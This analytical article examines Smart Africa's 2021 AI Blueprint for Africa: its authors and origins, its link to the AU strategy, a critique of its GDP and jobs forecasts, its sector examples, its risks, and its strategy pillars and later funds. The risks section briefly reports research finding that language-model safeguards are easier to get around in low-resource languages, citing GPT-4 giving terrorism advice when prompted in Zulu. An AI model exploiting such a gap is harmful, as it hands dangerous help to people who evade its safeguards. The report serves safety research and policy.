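# Smart Africa's 2021 Blueprint on Artificial Intelligence for Africa

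## What the Blueprint is and who made it

The *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint*, by Sedola, Pescino and Greene, is a 68-page document of advice to African governments on how to use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments with its secretariat in Kigali, Rwanda, published it as a "first edition" in 2021. South Africa led the project within the alliance, and Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported it. Much of the text is about national AI strategies, which are governments' published plans for developing, using and governing AI. A shorter part is about what African states could do together.

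The Blueprint has two stated objectives. The first is to set out the main opportunities and challenges that AI brings for Africa, along with ways to address them. The second is to make concrete policy recommendations so that African countries can benefit from the technology and limit its risks. In a foreword, Smart Africa's director general, Lacina Koné, also hopes for ethical AI policies across the continent, AI products "made in Africa for Africa", open data to support exchange and innovation, and investment to bring AI to market.

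The Blueprint is a set of non-binding guidelines, not a treaty or model law, and has no provisions for signature, ratification or reporting. Sedola and colleagues write that African states "can" use the guidelines to develop their own policies, and they advise against a single policy for the continent because African countries are developing so differently. According to GIZ's *Smart Africa* (2025), the alliance uses blueprints and pilot projects to test demand for an idea, then scales up the feasible ones across several countries. A blueprint is therefore an early step, and its effect depends on what governments do with it.

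### Smart Africa and the African Union

Smart Africa began at a summit in Kigali in October 2013. According to the International Social Security Association (ISSA), the heads of state of Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto there and promised to use information technology to speed up social and economic development. Cheap broadband was the main concern at first. Brookings' *Why Smart Africa is smart policy* describes the alliance's early tasks as developing continent-wide goals and best practices, and helping to raise money from donors and companies for programmes in the participating countries.

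The leaders of the African Union (AU) endorsed the manifesto in January 2014, but this did not make every African state a member of the alliance. The count closest in date to the Blueprint's publication is 32 member states in May 2022, from the Broadband Commission's *Smart Africa's Initiatives Towards Making Broadband Affordable in Africa*. Membership had reached 40 by April 2025, and GIZ's *Accelerating Africa's digital economy*, last updated in July 2026, puts it at 42.

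The AU is the intergovernmental organisation of all 55 African states, with an assembly of heads of state and a commission in Addis Ababa. It can adopt conventions that bind the states that ratify them. Smart Africa, by contrast, includes only the governments that have chosen to join, and it also has companies and international organisations as partners.

The AU and Smart Africa overlap at the leadership level. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda chairs Smart Africa's board. AllAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release, lists the other members as the heads of state, an AU commissioner, the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency), and representatives of companies and donors. The African Union reported that Amani Abou-Zeid, then its commissioner for infrastructure and energy, attended one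 board meeting to review progress on Smart Africa's main projects. So the AU knew about the alliance's work and contributed to the Blueprint, but the Blueprint is not AU policy.

Smart Africa organises much of its work as flagship projects, each led by a member state known as the champion country. South Africa's flagship bears the title "4th Industrial Revolution: innovation and artificial intelligence", and the Blueprint is part of it. (The "fourth industrial revolution" is a common name for the current wave of digital and automated technologies.)

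### Authors, editors and contributors

Three people wrote the text: Stefano Sedola, Andrea Junior Pescino and Tira Greene, all of GFA Consulting, a German consultancy that works on development projects. Eight others edited it. Four of these came from South Africa:

- Alfred Mashishi, a chief director in the South African government
- Tshilidzi Marwala, then vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg
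- Babu Paul and Wesley Doorsamy, of the same university's Institute for Intelligent Systems

Kim Schulte and Philipp Olbrich edited the Blueprint for GIZ, and Ralph Oyini Mbouna and Olivier Gakwaya for Smart Africa. Half of the editors worked for South Africa's government or one of its universities, so the country's role as champion was more than nominal. Consultants drafted the text.

Behind the authors and editors stood a working group. Smart Africa describes its members as experts from member states, the private sector, international organisations, donors and academia, together with entrepreneurs. The credits thank fifteen contributors:

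| Kind of contributor | Named in the credits |
|---|---|
| Governments | Rwanda, Uganda |
| African and international public bodies | African Union, NEPAD (the AU's development agency), International Telecommunication Union, World Bank, UN Global Pulse |
| Companies and industry bodies | Intel, Microsoft, Syniverse, GSMA (the mobile operators' association) |
| Professional, academic and non-profit bodies | IEEE (an engineers' association that also writes technical standards), Carnegie Mellon University, World Wide Web Foundation, Alliance4AI |

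With South Africa, that makes three governments, in an alliance that then had about thirty members. Experts from other member states may well have taken part without being mentioned, but judging by the published record, fairly few governments contributed to a document meant for the whole continent.

Several contributors also appear in the text as examples or recommendations. The Blueprint recommends IEEE's standards and a GSMA training course to governments, describes Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, and names GIZ among the donors that states should work with. None of this is improper, and the credits do not show who proposed what, but it would be a mistake to read those passages as a neutral survey of the field.

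The German support came through FAIR Forward, an AI programme that GIZ runs for the Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development (BMZ). BMZ's *FAIR Forward*, a fact sheet from May 2022, lists three aims for the programme: to open up access to training data and AI technology, to build local expertise, and to shape policy frameworks for AI based on human rights and data protection. The Blueprint falls under the third aim. FAIR Forward then had six partner countries (Ghana, India, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa), and the fact sheet's May 2024 edition adds Indonesia. All three governments named in the Blueprint's credits were FAIR Forward partners, which suggests that the programme's existing contacts had some influence on who took part.

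BMZ describes the Blueprint both as a recommendation for a "pan-African regulatory framework" and as a model for national strategies. The second description is closer to the text. Regulation is only one of the five areas the authors want a national strategy to cover, and they leave the choice of rules largely to each country.

### When the work took place

Smart Africa gives no start or end date for the working group. Research was probably under way by late February 2020, and the authors were still adding material at least nine months later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two footnotes cite online sources accessed on 24 and 26 February 2020. A world map shows AI strategies as of January 2020, with a note that several African countries had begun work on strategies since then. The most recent dated source is a press article of 30 November 2020 about AI and protein folding.

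The Blueprint gives only the year 2021 as its date. The online library uKESA lists it as Mashishi and Marwala (2021), *Artificial Intelligence for Africa*, and dates it 10 November 2021. That date is plausible, but it comes from a single catalogue entry, which names two of the editors as the authors and leaves out the three people who wrote the text.

### South Africa's Blueprint and Egypt's working group

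The Blueprint identifies South Africa as its champion throughout, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, wrote the first of its two forewords. Some descriptions of the Blueprint mistakenly name Egypt as the champion.

Ramaphosa also chaired the AU in 2020, and South African accounts tie the Blueprint to that role. In *Artificial intelligence regulation while encouraging innovation*, a speech given in Namibia, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, then South Africa's communications minister, said that Ramaphosa had called at the 2020 AU summit for a unified African approach to AI that would serve as a blueprint for member states. *Acceptance Statement by South African President H.E Cyril Ramaphosa* (2020), the speech he gave on taking the chair on 9 February, mentions AI in only one sentence, in a passage on digital skills. He suggested that the AU should look to establish an "Africa Artificial Intelligence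 (AI) Forum" that would include the diaspora, but did not mention a blueprint or common policies. In his later foreword, he described the forum as a place where African states would discuss their AI plans "in uniformity". He may have said more elsewhere at the summit, but the acceptance speech only weakly supports the link between his chairmanship and the Blueprint.

Ntshavheni also called the Blueprint a draft that "would be tabled at the AU soon". The AU adopted its own strategy in July 2024, and Egypt did lead the process that produced it.

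The Egyptian process started before Ramaphosa took the chair. In 2019, while President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt chaired the AU, African communications ministers adopted the Sharm El Sheikh Declaration and agreed in it to set up a working group on AI. Ntshavheni lists the group's tasks as creating a common African stance, developing a framework for building AI skills and capacity across Africa, and establishing a think tank to assess possible joint projects. The group first met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. DataGuidance's *AU AI Working Group holds first session* reports that members discussed an African AI strategy, following a proposal by Egypt, and compared the approaches of Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Egypt chaired the group and led about 20 countries in drafting the strategy.

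The two efforts were easy to confuse because both involved a working group on AI, ran at about the same time and sought a common African position. Sedola and colleagues mention that the other group was "also developing a unified continental strategy". The two efforts also had some contact, since the acknowledgements in the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) include Olivier Gakwaya, one of the Blueprint's two editors from Smart Africa.

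South Africa led the development of the Blueprint, a guide for African countries writing national AI strategies, but had not yet written a comprehensive strategy of its own. In *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, a case study for the International Science Council, Chiwewe and Marivate call the country instrumental in developing the Blueprint and describe South Africa's lack of such a strategy as an overriding challenge.

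### African AI policy in 2020 and 2021

The Blueprint addresses governments that had mostly just begun to think about AI. It notes that few African countries had joined the worldwide move towards national AI strategies. It also cites the Global AI Index, a ranking of 62 countries by the news company Tortoise Media, which placed Tunisia, South Africa, Morocco, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria in its two lowest groups, "waking up" and "nascent".

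Mauritius was ahead of the rest, having published its strategy in November 2018. Sedola and colleagues count six other countries "at various stages" but describe activity in seven. Egypt had a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, and South Africa had a National Expert Advisory Group. Kenya, Tunisia and Uganda had each set up a task force. Ghana was working with UN Global Pulse, the UN secretary-general's initiative on big data and AI, to survey its AI sector and outline a strategy. Rwanda had begun consultations on a national policy with a focus on ethics.

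The authors are not always careful about how far each country had got with its AI strategy. In the second chapter they discuss "Kenya's AI strategy" as though the government had adopted one, but their source for its implementation plan is a 2019 report by the Kenyan task force on AI and distributed ledgers (the technology behind blockchain). They also list Mauritius among the countries that started on strategies after January 2020, although it had started more than a year before then.

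Some companies had moved earlier than most governments. IBM opened research laboratories in Nairobi in 2012 and Johannesburg in 2015, according to Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2022). The Blueprint treats the early stage of public policy as a reason for African states to act together. It argues that a common position would give them more weight in international negotiations, and that governments and regulators could save effort by learning from one another while their strategies were still unwritten.

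### What the authors mean by AI, and how the document is organised

Sedola and colleagues define AI as any technology that enables machines to emulate the human abilities to "sense, comprehend and act". In the glossary, they add that machine intelligence differs from natural intelligence, which involves consciousness and emotion. The definition is very broad, and they apply it loosely. Their examples include voice assistants, online translation, search engines and, at one point, supermarket payment terminals, which can work without AI.

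Machine learning is the part of AI that matters most for the Blueprint's recommendations. The Blueprint defines it as the science of getting computers to act without explicit programming. The system finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new data. The Blueprint gives the example of a tool for reading X-rays, which improves by processing large numbers of images that radiologists have already labelled. If the images or labels are poor, the tool will be poor too, and much of what the Blueprint later recommends on data follows from this.

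The Blueprint also calls AI a "general-purpose technology", an economists' term for an invention that can affect a whole economy, such as the steam engine, electricity or the internet. It therefore treats AI as a matter for national planning, not only for a science or telecoms ministry.

The Blueprint has seven chapters. The first introduces AI and the case for a strategy, and the second draws lessons from countries that already had one. Chapter 3 sets out five areas for a national strategy, which the authors call pillars: human capital, "from lab to market", networking, infrastructure and regulation. Chapter 4 covers governance and ethics, and chapter 5 collects examples of AI in sectors such as farming, health and finance. Chapter 6 proposes joint action by African states, and chapter 7 gathers the recommendations.

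## The benefits it expected and the risks it named

### The argument for acting

The Blueprint's first chapter makes an economic argument for national AI strategies, starting from its view of AI as a general-purpose technology. Sedola and colleagues expect AI to raise growth in three ways: businesses automate more work, existing staff get better tools, and consumers buy more because products improve or suit them more closely. However, the USA, China and Europe lead AI development, and will probably take most of the economic gains and dominate policy debates. The Blueprint therefore argues that African states must act, or others will develop, apply and regulate the technology without them.

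The Blueprint warns that a country without its own AI infrastructure and skills will be "less relevant in the global AI landscape". That may be true of its standing among AI producers, but it does not show that its farmers or patients would do badly with imported AI. Countries can benefit from a general-purpose technology they did not invent, as most did with electricity and the internet. The same chapter contains a better reason to act, which is that tools for local problems need local data on languages, spending and crops, and foreign companies may not collect it. This supports investment in African data more clearly than it supports an AI industry in every country.

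### The growth forecast

The chapter's boldest forecast is that AI "has the potential to double a country's GDP growth rate by 2035". A footnote dates the source to 2020, but the consulting firm Accenture published the forecast in September 2016. It covers 12 developed economies, according to Accenture's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016). The study itself, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, modelled the USA, Japan and ten European countries, but no African ones.

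In the model, growth at least doubles in some of the 12 countries but not all. It rises from 0.8% to 2.7% a year in Japan, but only from 2.6% to 4.6% in the USA and from 2.5% to 3.9% in the United Kingdom.

Most of the gain also depends on the assumption that AI is a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes labour and capital more productive. Purdy and Daugherty treated AI as a separate factor on the grounds that it can do people's work at scale and, unlike ordinary machinery, improves over time. They calculated American output in 2035 both ways. If AI only raises productivity in the usual way, output is $897 billion above a baseline of about $23.8 trillion. Treating AI as a new factor adds another $7.4 trillion, or about nine-tenths of the total gain. The Blueprint repeats the phrase "new factor of production"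 but does not explain how much of the forecast depends on it.

Frontier Economics advised Accenture on the modelling. In *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*, it expected growth rates to double in "adopting countries" only if they invested in the technology.

Forecasts that did include Africa were more modest. PwC, another consulting firm, expected AI to make global GDP 14% higher in 2030, with the largest boost, 26%, in China, according to IT-Online. ITWeb reported that PwC expected gains of less than 6% of GDP in developing countries, including those in Africa, because they would adopt AI much more slowly. Unlike Accenture's figures, these support the claim that the leading economies will gain most. But PwC attributes the smaller gains to slow adoption, which a country can speed up without building its own AI industry.

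The Blueprint gives one GDP forecast specific to sub-Saharan Africa, from a study by Microsoft and PwC. The study estimates that environmental uses of AI in energy and transport could raise GDP by 1.3% and cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3% by 2030. Spread over ten years, that GDP gain would add little more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Other uses of AI would add to that, but they would have to add a great deal to double the growth rate.

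Large forecasts of AI's economic benefits still circulate. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, quote an estimate that AI will contribute $2.9 trillion to the African economy by 2030. The figure is roughly the continent's present annual output, and they do not explain how it was calculated. Even the upside scenario in a more recent global forecast by PwC adds only about one percentage point a year to growth, half of what Accenture expected for the USA.

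### The Sustainable Development Goals

The Blueprint also connects AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a set of 17 goals with 169 targets for 2030. It quotes a finding that AI could help achieve 128 of the targets and hinder 58. The source is a preprint by Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019), *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*. The published version (2020), which has slightly higher counts of 134 and 59, had been out for six weeks when the preprint was consulted for the Blueprint.

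For each target, the researchers asked whether published evidence showed that AI could help or hinder it, and a single study was enough. A target could count on both sides, and at least 24 of the 169 must have done so, since 134 and 59 add up to 193. The totals show how widely researchers have found some connection between AI and the goals, but not how large or likely the effects are.

Vinuesa and colleagues then weighted the evidence, giving full weight to studies whose data and methods allowed general conclusions and a quarter weight to purely theoretical work. The share of targets that AI could help fell from 79% to 71%, and the share that it could hinder fell from 35% to 23%. The evidence of harm was therefore weaker than the evidence of benefit, but Vinuesa and colleagues cautioned that AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results, and that harmful effects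 may take longer to find.

The researchers found only a handful of examples of AI applied to the goals in countries without strong AI research. This is their most useful finding for African governments, but the Blueprint leaves it out. Many of the promising studies also took place in laboratories, or used prototypes or small datasets. The Blueprint does repeat the researchers' warning that AI could increase inequality among and within countries.

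A later systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, covered AI that people were already using. The reviewers found that none of these uses was directly linked to the goals on poverty, clean water or energy, and only 2.3% were directly linked to the goal on hunger. Vinuesa and colleagues had counted every target under the poverty, water and energy goals as one that AI might help achieve. The results are compatible because the review excludes indirect effects, such as a health tool that also reduces poverty. Still, the 128 targets are ones that AI might help achieve, and a government should not assume that AI was already helping with them.

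### The jobs forecast

In the chapter on national strategies, Sedola and colleagues write that AI "will create much more jobs than it destroys". They cite the World Economic Forum, which expected automation to displace 75 million jobs by 2022 and 133 million new ones to emerge.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* gives these figures with more reservations. The Forum surveyed large companies that together employed more than 15 million people. The companies expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The Forum scaled these answers up to all large employers outside agriculture worldwide, called the result "one set of estimates" and advised readers to treat it with caution. It also attributed some of the new jobs to growing middle classes and population change, so AI does not account for all 133 million.

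The forecast is an especially poor guide to Africa. The 313 responses covered 20 economies, of which only South Africa's was African. The World Economic Forum also left out small and medium-sized firms and informal work. According to the Blueprint, agriculture employs more than 65% of the region's labour force, so the forecast excludes most of the workers African governments would need to plan for.

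The Forum has since changed its forecast several times. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, it warned that job creation was slowing while job destruction accelerated. That edition came out in October 2020, when the Blueprint was still being expanded, but the Blueprint kept the 2018 figures. The outlook turned negative in *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* and strongly positive again in the *Future of Jobs Report 2025*.

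| Edition | Forecast period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | To 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | To 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | Next five years | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | To 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the 2023 figures cover only the 673 million jobs in the Forum's dataset. All the figures are also forecasts, not counts of jobs created or lost, so the later editions do not show whether the prediction for 2022 came true. Still, the forecasts are too unstable to support a statement about what AI "will" do, since the expected net change went from +58 million to −14 million within five years and then to +78 million.

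### Examples from the priority sectors

Smart Africa's working group expected AI to matter most in six areas: agriculture, education, health, financial services, energy and transport, and government services. The Blueprint gives a mixed collection of examples for most of them in a chapter called "Use cases for AI made in Africa for Africa".

| Example | African? | AI in the description | Result given |
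|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Umuganda's speech data | Yes, Rwanda | Training data and a text-to-speech model | None |
| Images of diseased cassava roots | Yes, Uganda | Data that could train AI, but no tool | None |
| Sowing app in Andhra Pradesh | No, India | Advice on sowing from weather forecasts and soil data | 30% higher average yield |
| Babyl | Rwandan service, British owner | Medical advice and appointments | None |
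| Zenith Bank and ALAT apps | Yes, Nigeria | None | Accounts open in under five minutes (ALAT) |

Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan start-up, best fits the chapter's title. It collects recordings of Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, and makes them freely available on Common Voice, a platform run by the software organisation Mozilla. It was also developing a model to read government announcements aloud to people who cannot see or read. Sedola and colleagues imagine a farmer who cannot read asking a computer for advice in her own language. That computer would also have to recognise speech, but the open recordings could help developers build this too, even if the start-up closed.

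The cassava images are also training data rather than a finished tool. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda and her colleagues photographed cross-sections of roots with dead tissue, a sign of disease, to teach software to recognise it. The Blueprint suggests that such a dataset could be useful to the whole continent, which is plausible because farmers in many African countries grow cassava.

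The one impressive result in the farming section is a 30% higher average yield per hectare in India, which the Blueprint credits to an app that advises farmers when to sow. The government of Andhra Pradesh, the crop research institute ICRISAT and Microsoft, one of the Blueprint's contributors, developed the app. The Blueprint gives no source for the figure, no number of farms and no comparison group. Yields vary with the rain, and farmers who take up an app may differ from those who do not, so it is impossible to tell from the figure alone how much the app contributed.

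Only one of the five education examples, the Kenyan text-message learning service M-Shule, is African, and the Blueprint gives no results for it. The performance figures are for an AI teaching assistant at Georgia Tech in the USA, which answered students' questions with 97% accuracy, and for the Chinese company Squirrel AI, whose own studies suggest that its lessons are five to ten times as efficient as traditional courses.

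Babyl was a working health service in Rwanda that cooperated with the national healthcare scheme. It used AI to give medical advice and arrange appointments, while AI diagnosis was still planned. Its dependence on one foreign owner made it more fragile than an open dataset, and it closed after its British parent company, Babylon Health, collapsed in 2023.

The Nigerian banking apps seem out of place in the chapter. Zenith Bank's app lets customers pay by scanning a code. ALAT, a digital bank that Wema Bank launched in 2017, lets customers open accounts by phone and submit photographs of identity documents. Banks can use AI to check documents or detect fraud, but the descriptions don't mention any such use. At most, the apps show that some Nigerian bank customers were ready for digital services.

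### The risks, and what later research adds

The Blueprint's "overarching challenge" is exclusion from the development, use and regulation of AI, and most of the other risks it names are reasons why exclusion is likely. Low digitalisation leaves Africa with little local data to train AI on. Specialists are scarce because few universities and research centres can train them and many schools do not teach science and technology systematically. Storing and processing data is expensive. Poor access to electricity is another problem, and Sedola and colleagues attribute the low scores of Nigeria and Kenya in the Global AI Index to it.

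These are all obstacles to getting AI. The Blueprint gives less space to the harm AI might do once a country has it. It lists job losses as a concern from South Africa, in one sentence about challenges in particular countries, and later adds that the pandemic was accelerating job displacement.

The Blueprint explains bias more fully. It says that most health datasets come from limited groups of patients in a few regions and that very few are relevant to Africa, so a system trained on them may serve African patients badly. A footnote quotes a finding that only one of ten breast-imaging products disclosed the demographics of the patients in its data. The Blueprint extends the concern to decisions about housing, education and social benefits, which leads into its proposals on ethics.

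In the Brookings paper from 2025, Wiaterek and two colleagues observe that African leaders seem to have paid more attention to bias than to other AI risks. The Blueprint fits that description. The researchers worry more about advanced AI systems, whose effects they expect to be disproportionately severe in Africa. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, work better in English than in African languages, where they produce more false statements. Their safeguards are also easier to get around in languages with little training data. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, produced advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. The researchers also mention AI-generated presenters used to spread disinformation in Burkina Faso, and warn of more damaging armed conflicts, attacks on infrastructure and even human extinction.

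The evidence is strongest on language, where the gap is already measurable and follows directly from the shortage of local data that the Blueprint describes. The argument that Africa would suffer more from the largest dangers is less direct. It rests on the reasonable idea that attacks and accidents do most harm where governments are least prepared, but the paper has no estimate of how much worse the effects would be.

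Wiaterek and colleagues conclude that Africa needs its own experts to test AI systems and study their effects. Because single countries may take one or two years or more to build up national AI governance, the researchers want the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa initiated, to convene a working group first and then set up a permanent regional task force. They also argue that Africa's exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cuts it off from important information about risks. They overstate the exclusion, since Kenya was a founding member of the network, but a single member still gives the continent little representation.

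The worry about exclusion has therefore lasted, but it has changed. In 2021 the worry was mainly that African countries would miss the economic gains and have no voice in the rules. Smart Africa's director general, Lacina Koné, still makes that case, and Wiaterek and colleagues quote him on the "definite economic setback" that would follow from not investing. They themselves worry that African countries will use powerful AI without being able to check whether it is safe for them.

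The Blueprint also does not discuss the working conditions of the people who label data, although its example of an X-ray tool depends on labelled images. Workers in Kenya have since labelled text and images for foreign AI companies, and their low pay and exposure to violent material became a public controversy.

Some of these omissions are understandable. The Blueprint was finished before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when few governments were planning for general-purpose chatbots. But misuse by governments and political groups was already a familiar subject. Vinuesa and colleagues had written in January 2020 about propaganda, autonomous weapons and "citizen scores" that control social behaviour. The Blueprint mentions "political abuse" once, as a possible result of badly informed governance. Its section on COVID-19 presents China's use of AI to support restrictions on people's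 movement as a success, and does not discuss what else a government could do with such a system.

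## National strategies, skills, business and infrastructure

### Lessons from other countries

Having argued that African governments should act, Sedola and colleagues look at how other governments had gone about it. They draw six lessons:

- AI belongs in a wider, long-term strategy. Denmark wants to automate some jobs because it is short of workers, while Mauritius hopes to revive its traditional industries.
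- Governments must balance support for AI against its risks. Singapore keeps its national strategy separate from its guidance for companies, the Model AI Governance Framework of 2019.
- The process can matter as much as the plan. Canada's strategy helped AI centres across the country to work together.
- A strategy needs concrete actions. China's plan of July 2017 has goals for research, industry, training and standards, among other things.
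- AI should serve the public, and the public should have a say. Germany planned a broad debate on how AI should fit into society.
- A strategy is also a message to citizens and the world. The United Arab Emirates publicises its projects through a programme called BRAIN (Building a Responsible AI Nation).

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the examples describe government plans. The Canadian one describes economic results, such as new jobs and products, but without figures.

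Kenya, which appears under two of the lessons, is the weakest example. Its supposed strategy was the 2019 task force report, and the government adopted an actual strategy only in 2025. Sedola and colleagues praise measures that a government might want even if it had no interest in AI, including broadband for schools and hospitals, digital identity checks and online storage of official documents.

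The Blueprint sets out five pillars for a national strategy: human capital (education and training), "from lab to market" (turning research into businesses and public services), networking (partnerships at home and abroad), infrastructure (electricity, internet access, computing and data) and regulation (including ethical guidelines and technical standards).

### Human capital

Sedola and colleagues want basic coding, mathematics and critical thinking in the curriculum from primary school onwards, so that more students can study AI later. They also want universities to offer specialised AI programmes and courses that combine AI with farming, health care or economics. For people who already work, the Blueprint suggests online courses and incentives for companies that train staff on the job. It also recommends that governments draw on the African diaspora and bring more women into the field.

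The most ambitious proposal is a network of African AI centres of excellence. Their researchers would work with companies and civil society on local problems, and advise governments. The network would build on existing institutions, such as the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and the University of Johannesburg. The Blueprint also calls for solid spending on laboratories and research, because other countries compete for the same experts.

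Many governments have since started programmes of this kind. *AI governance in Africa*, a case study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials and experts from 12 African countries. It lists AI training from the fourth grade in Egypt, coding in Tunisian primary schools, a nationwide AI curriculum in Kenya, and Ghana's One Million Coders Programme. It does not report how many people have completed these programmes.

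Africa was still short of AI skills in 2026. The OECD found shortages among regulators as well as developers, made worse by trained people leaving. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, but an analysis published by allAfrica in 2025 put Africans at 4% of the global AI workforce, a figure that depends on who counts as an AI worker.

The Blueprint emphasises young people and researchers but has little on training for civil servants beyond the GSMA course. The OECD recommends AI training for the whole civil service, with special programmes for regulators. Officials must buy, supervise and use AI systems, often long before today's schoolchildren reach the labour market.

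### From lab to market

The second pillar deals with AI that never gets beyond a laboratory or pilot project. Sedola and colleagues recommend business incubators and accelerators, which give new companies training and support, and want them to work closely with leading universities. They also recommend that governments fund joint research by universities and industry, and that public agencies be among the first customers for the resulting products. This would give a young company income and a working example to show other buyers. The Blueprint also proposes joint regional investment funds, with money from governments, industry and donors.

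The Blueprint notes that investors put $155 million of venture capital into American companies in a single morning, twice what Southern Africa received in all of 2017. But funding for African technology start-ups was growing fast, from $1.16 billion in 2018 to $2.02 billion in 2019. Those totals cover all kinds of technology, so they are a poor guide to AI funding. The Blueprint's AI examples are much smaller, such as the $7 million that the Tunisian start-up InstaDeep raised in 2019. InstaDeep grew into an international business, but BioNTech, the German vaccine maker, bought it in 2023.

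African AI companies still raise modest sums from private investors. Launch Base Africa (2026), a start-up news service, counted at least 28 that raised money in 2025. The four largest rounds it names, for Intella, KERA Health, Thunders and Cerebrium, total $40 million. It also reports that AI funding had fallen 90% by mid-2026, while investors were lending heavily to other African businesses and infrastructure. With so few deals, one or two large rounds can greatly change the total, so the percentage is a poor guide to the long-term trend.

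Venture capital may also be a poor fit for the Blueprint's priorities. Agriculture is the first sector on its list, but the OECD found that small farmers are rarely willing, and often unable, to pay for AI advice. It also found that they adopt such advice when it reaches them through people they trust, such as agricultural advisers and cooperatives. An app can therefore help farmers without earning enough to repay an investor. Public purchasing suits such apps better than an accelerator does, provided the agency buying the app has a budget to continue after the pilot.

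### The Africa Declaration and its fund

The Blueprint's idea of a regional investment fund returned on a far larger scale in April 2025, when ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali. The declaration makes joint commitments on skills, data, computing, markets, investment and governance. The text, in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), carries the names of 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. Its preamble describes the declaration as "in alignment with" several documents, including the Blueprint. The declaration also endorses an Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa's board set up that November.

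The declaration promises a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with public, private and philanthropic money. That is about 30 times the venture capital that all African technology start-ups raised in 2019. The declaration names no contributors and gives no starting date. In January 2026 it was still unclear who would contribute or how the fund would operate, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality*. It is also unclear whether anyone has paid into it since.

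Other institutions and investors have announced their own plans:

| Plan | Amount | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund, April 2025 | $60 billion | Contributors unknown in January 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates investment, 2025 | $1 billion | Announcement |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative, February 2026 | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Preparing for delivery in October 2026 |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund, November 2026 | $10 billion | Proposal |
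| South African venture fund, November 2026 | R100 million | Plan with the president's backing |

Peyton (2025) reported in *UAE Announces $1 Billion Initiative to Expand AI in Africa* that the Emirati money is for AI infrastructure and services across the continent. The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) hope their AI 10 Billion Initiative will help create 40 million jobs (Cape Argus, 2026). Eight months after the launch, UNDP sent a delegation to the bank's headquarters to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

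Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the same bank, proposed the Frontier Technology Fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). The South African fund is tiny by comparison, but entrepreneurs plan to aim it directly at local AI start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit*). The amounts in the table are targets and pledges, and some of the plans may compete for the same donors, so adding them together would give a misleading total.

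### Networking

Sedola and colleagues call partnerships and broad participation "probably the most critical factor" in building a useful AI sector. The Blueprint recommends that governments bring together companies, researchers, industry associations and international organisations, and try to attract skilled people and firms from abroad. It also calls for more African delegates on the international committees that write technical standards. Engineers around the world build products to these standards, so a country that doesn't help write them may have to accept rules that don't account for local conditions, such as slow rural internet connections.

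The Blueprint gives this pillar less than a page, despite its supposed importance. It mainly recommends schemes from three of its own contributors, UN Global Pulse, GSMA and IEEE. It does not estimate how much travel money and staff time a committee seat requires, or suggest which committees small countries should join.

Masakhane, a community that researchers organised themselves, provides some of the best evidence for networking. It has brought together linguists and AI researchers from across Africa since 2018. According to the OECD, they have built open tests for language technology in more than 100 African languages, along with datasets for translation and speech recognition. Masakhane started before the Blueprint, so it isn't a result of it, but it shows that Africans can share work across borders without waiting for every government to finish a strategy.

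### Infrastructure and the pan-African cloud

The infrastructure pillar starts with electricity and network coverage, since AI services are of little use to people who cannot charge a phone or get a signal. Sedola and colleagues also want faster broadband, secure data centres and better access to cloud computing, which lets users rent computing power over the internet. They cite the Centre for High Performance Computing in South Africa, which then had the continent's fastest supercomputer, and a newer one in Senegal.

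The Blueprint's main joint proposal is a "federated" pan-African cloud, in which countries would keep their own computers but link them through shared software and rules. A researcher in one country could then use machines or data in another. The work would begin with an inventory of existing computing capacity. Governments would then pool investments and agree who could use the system and on what terms. Universities, companies, public bodies and the centres of excellence would all have access.

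A federated cloud could make better use of machines that would otherwise stand idle, and spare small countries the cost of building everything themselves. However, it would not match a single very large data centre for training large AI models, because the chips must exchange data constantly and very quickly, which is difficult over long distances. It is better suited to storing shared data, running trained models and handling many smaller research projects. It would need reliable connections between countries and compatible rules on data. The Blueprint gives no cost, location or operator for the cloud.

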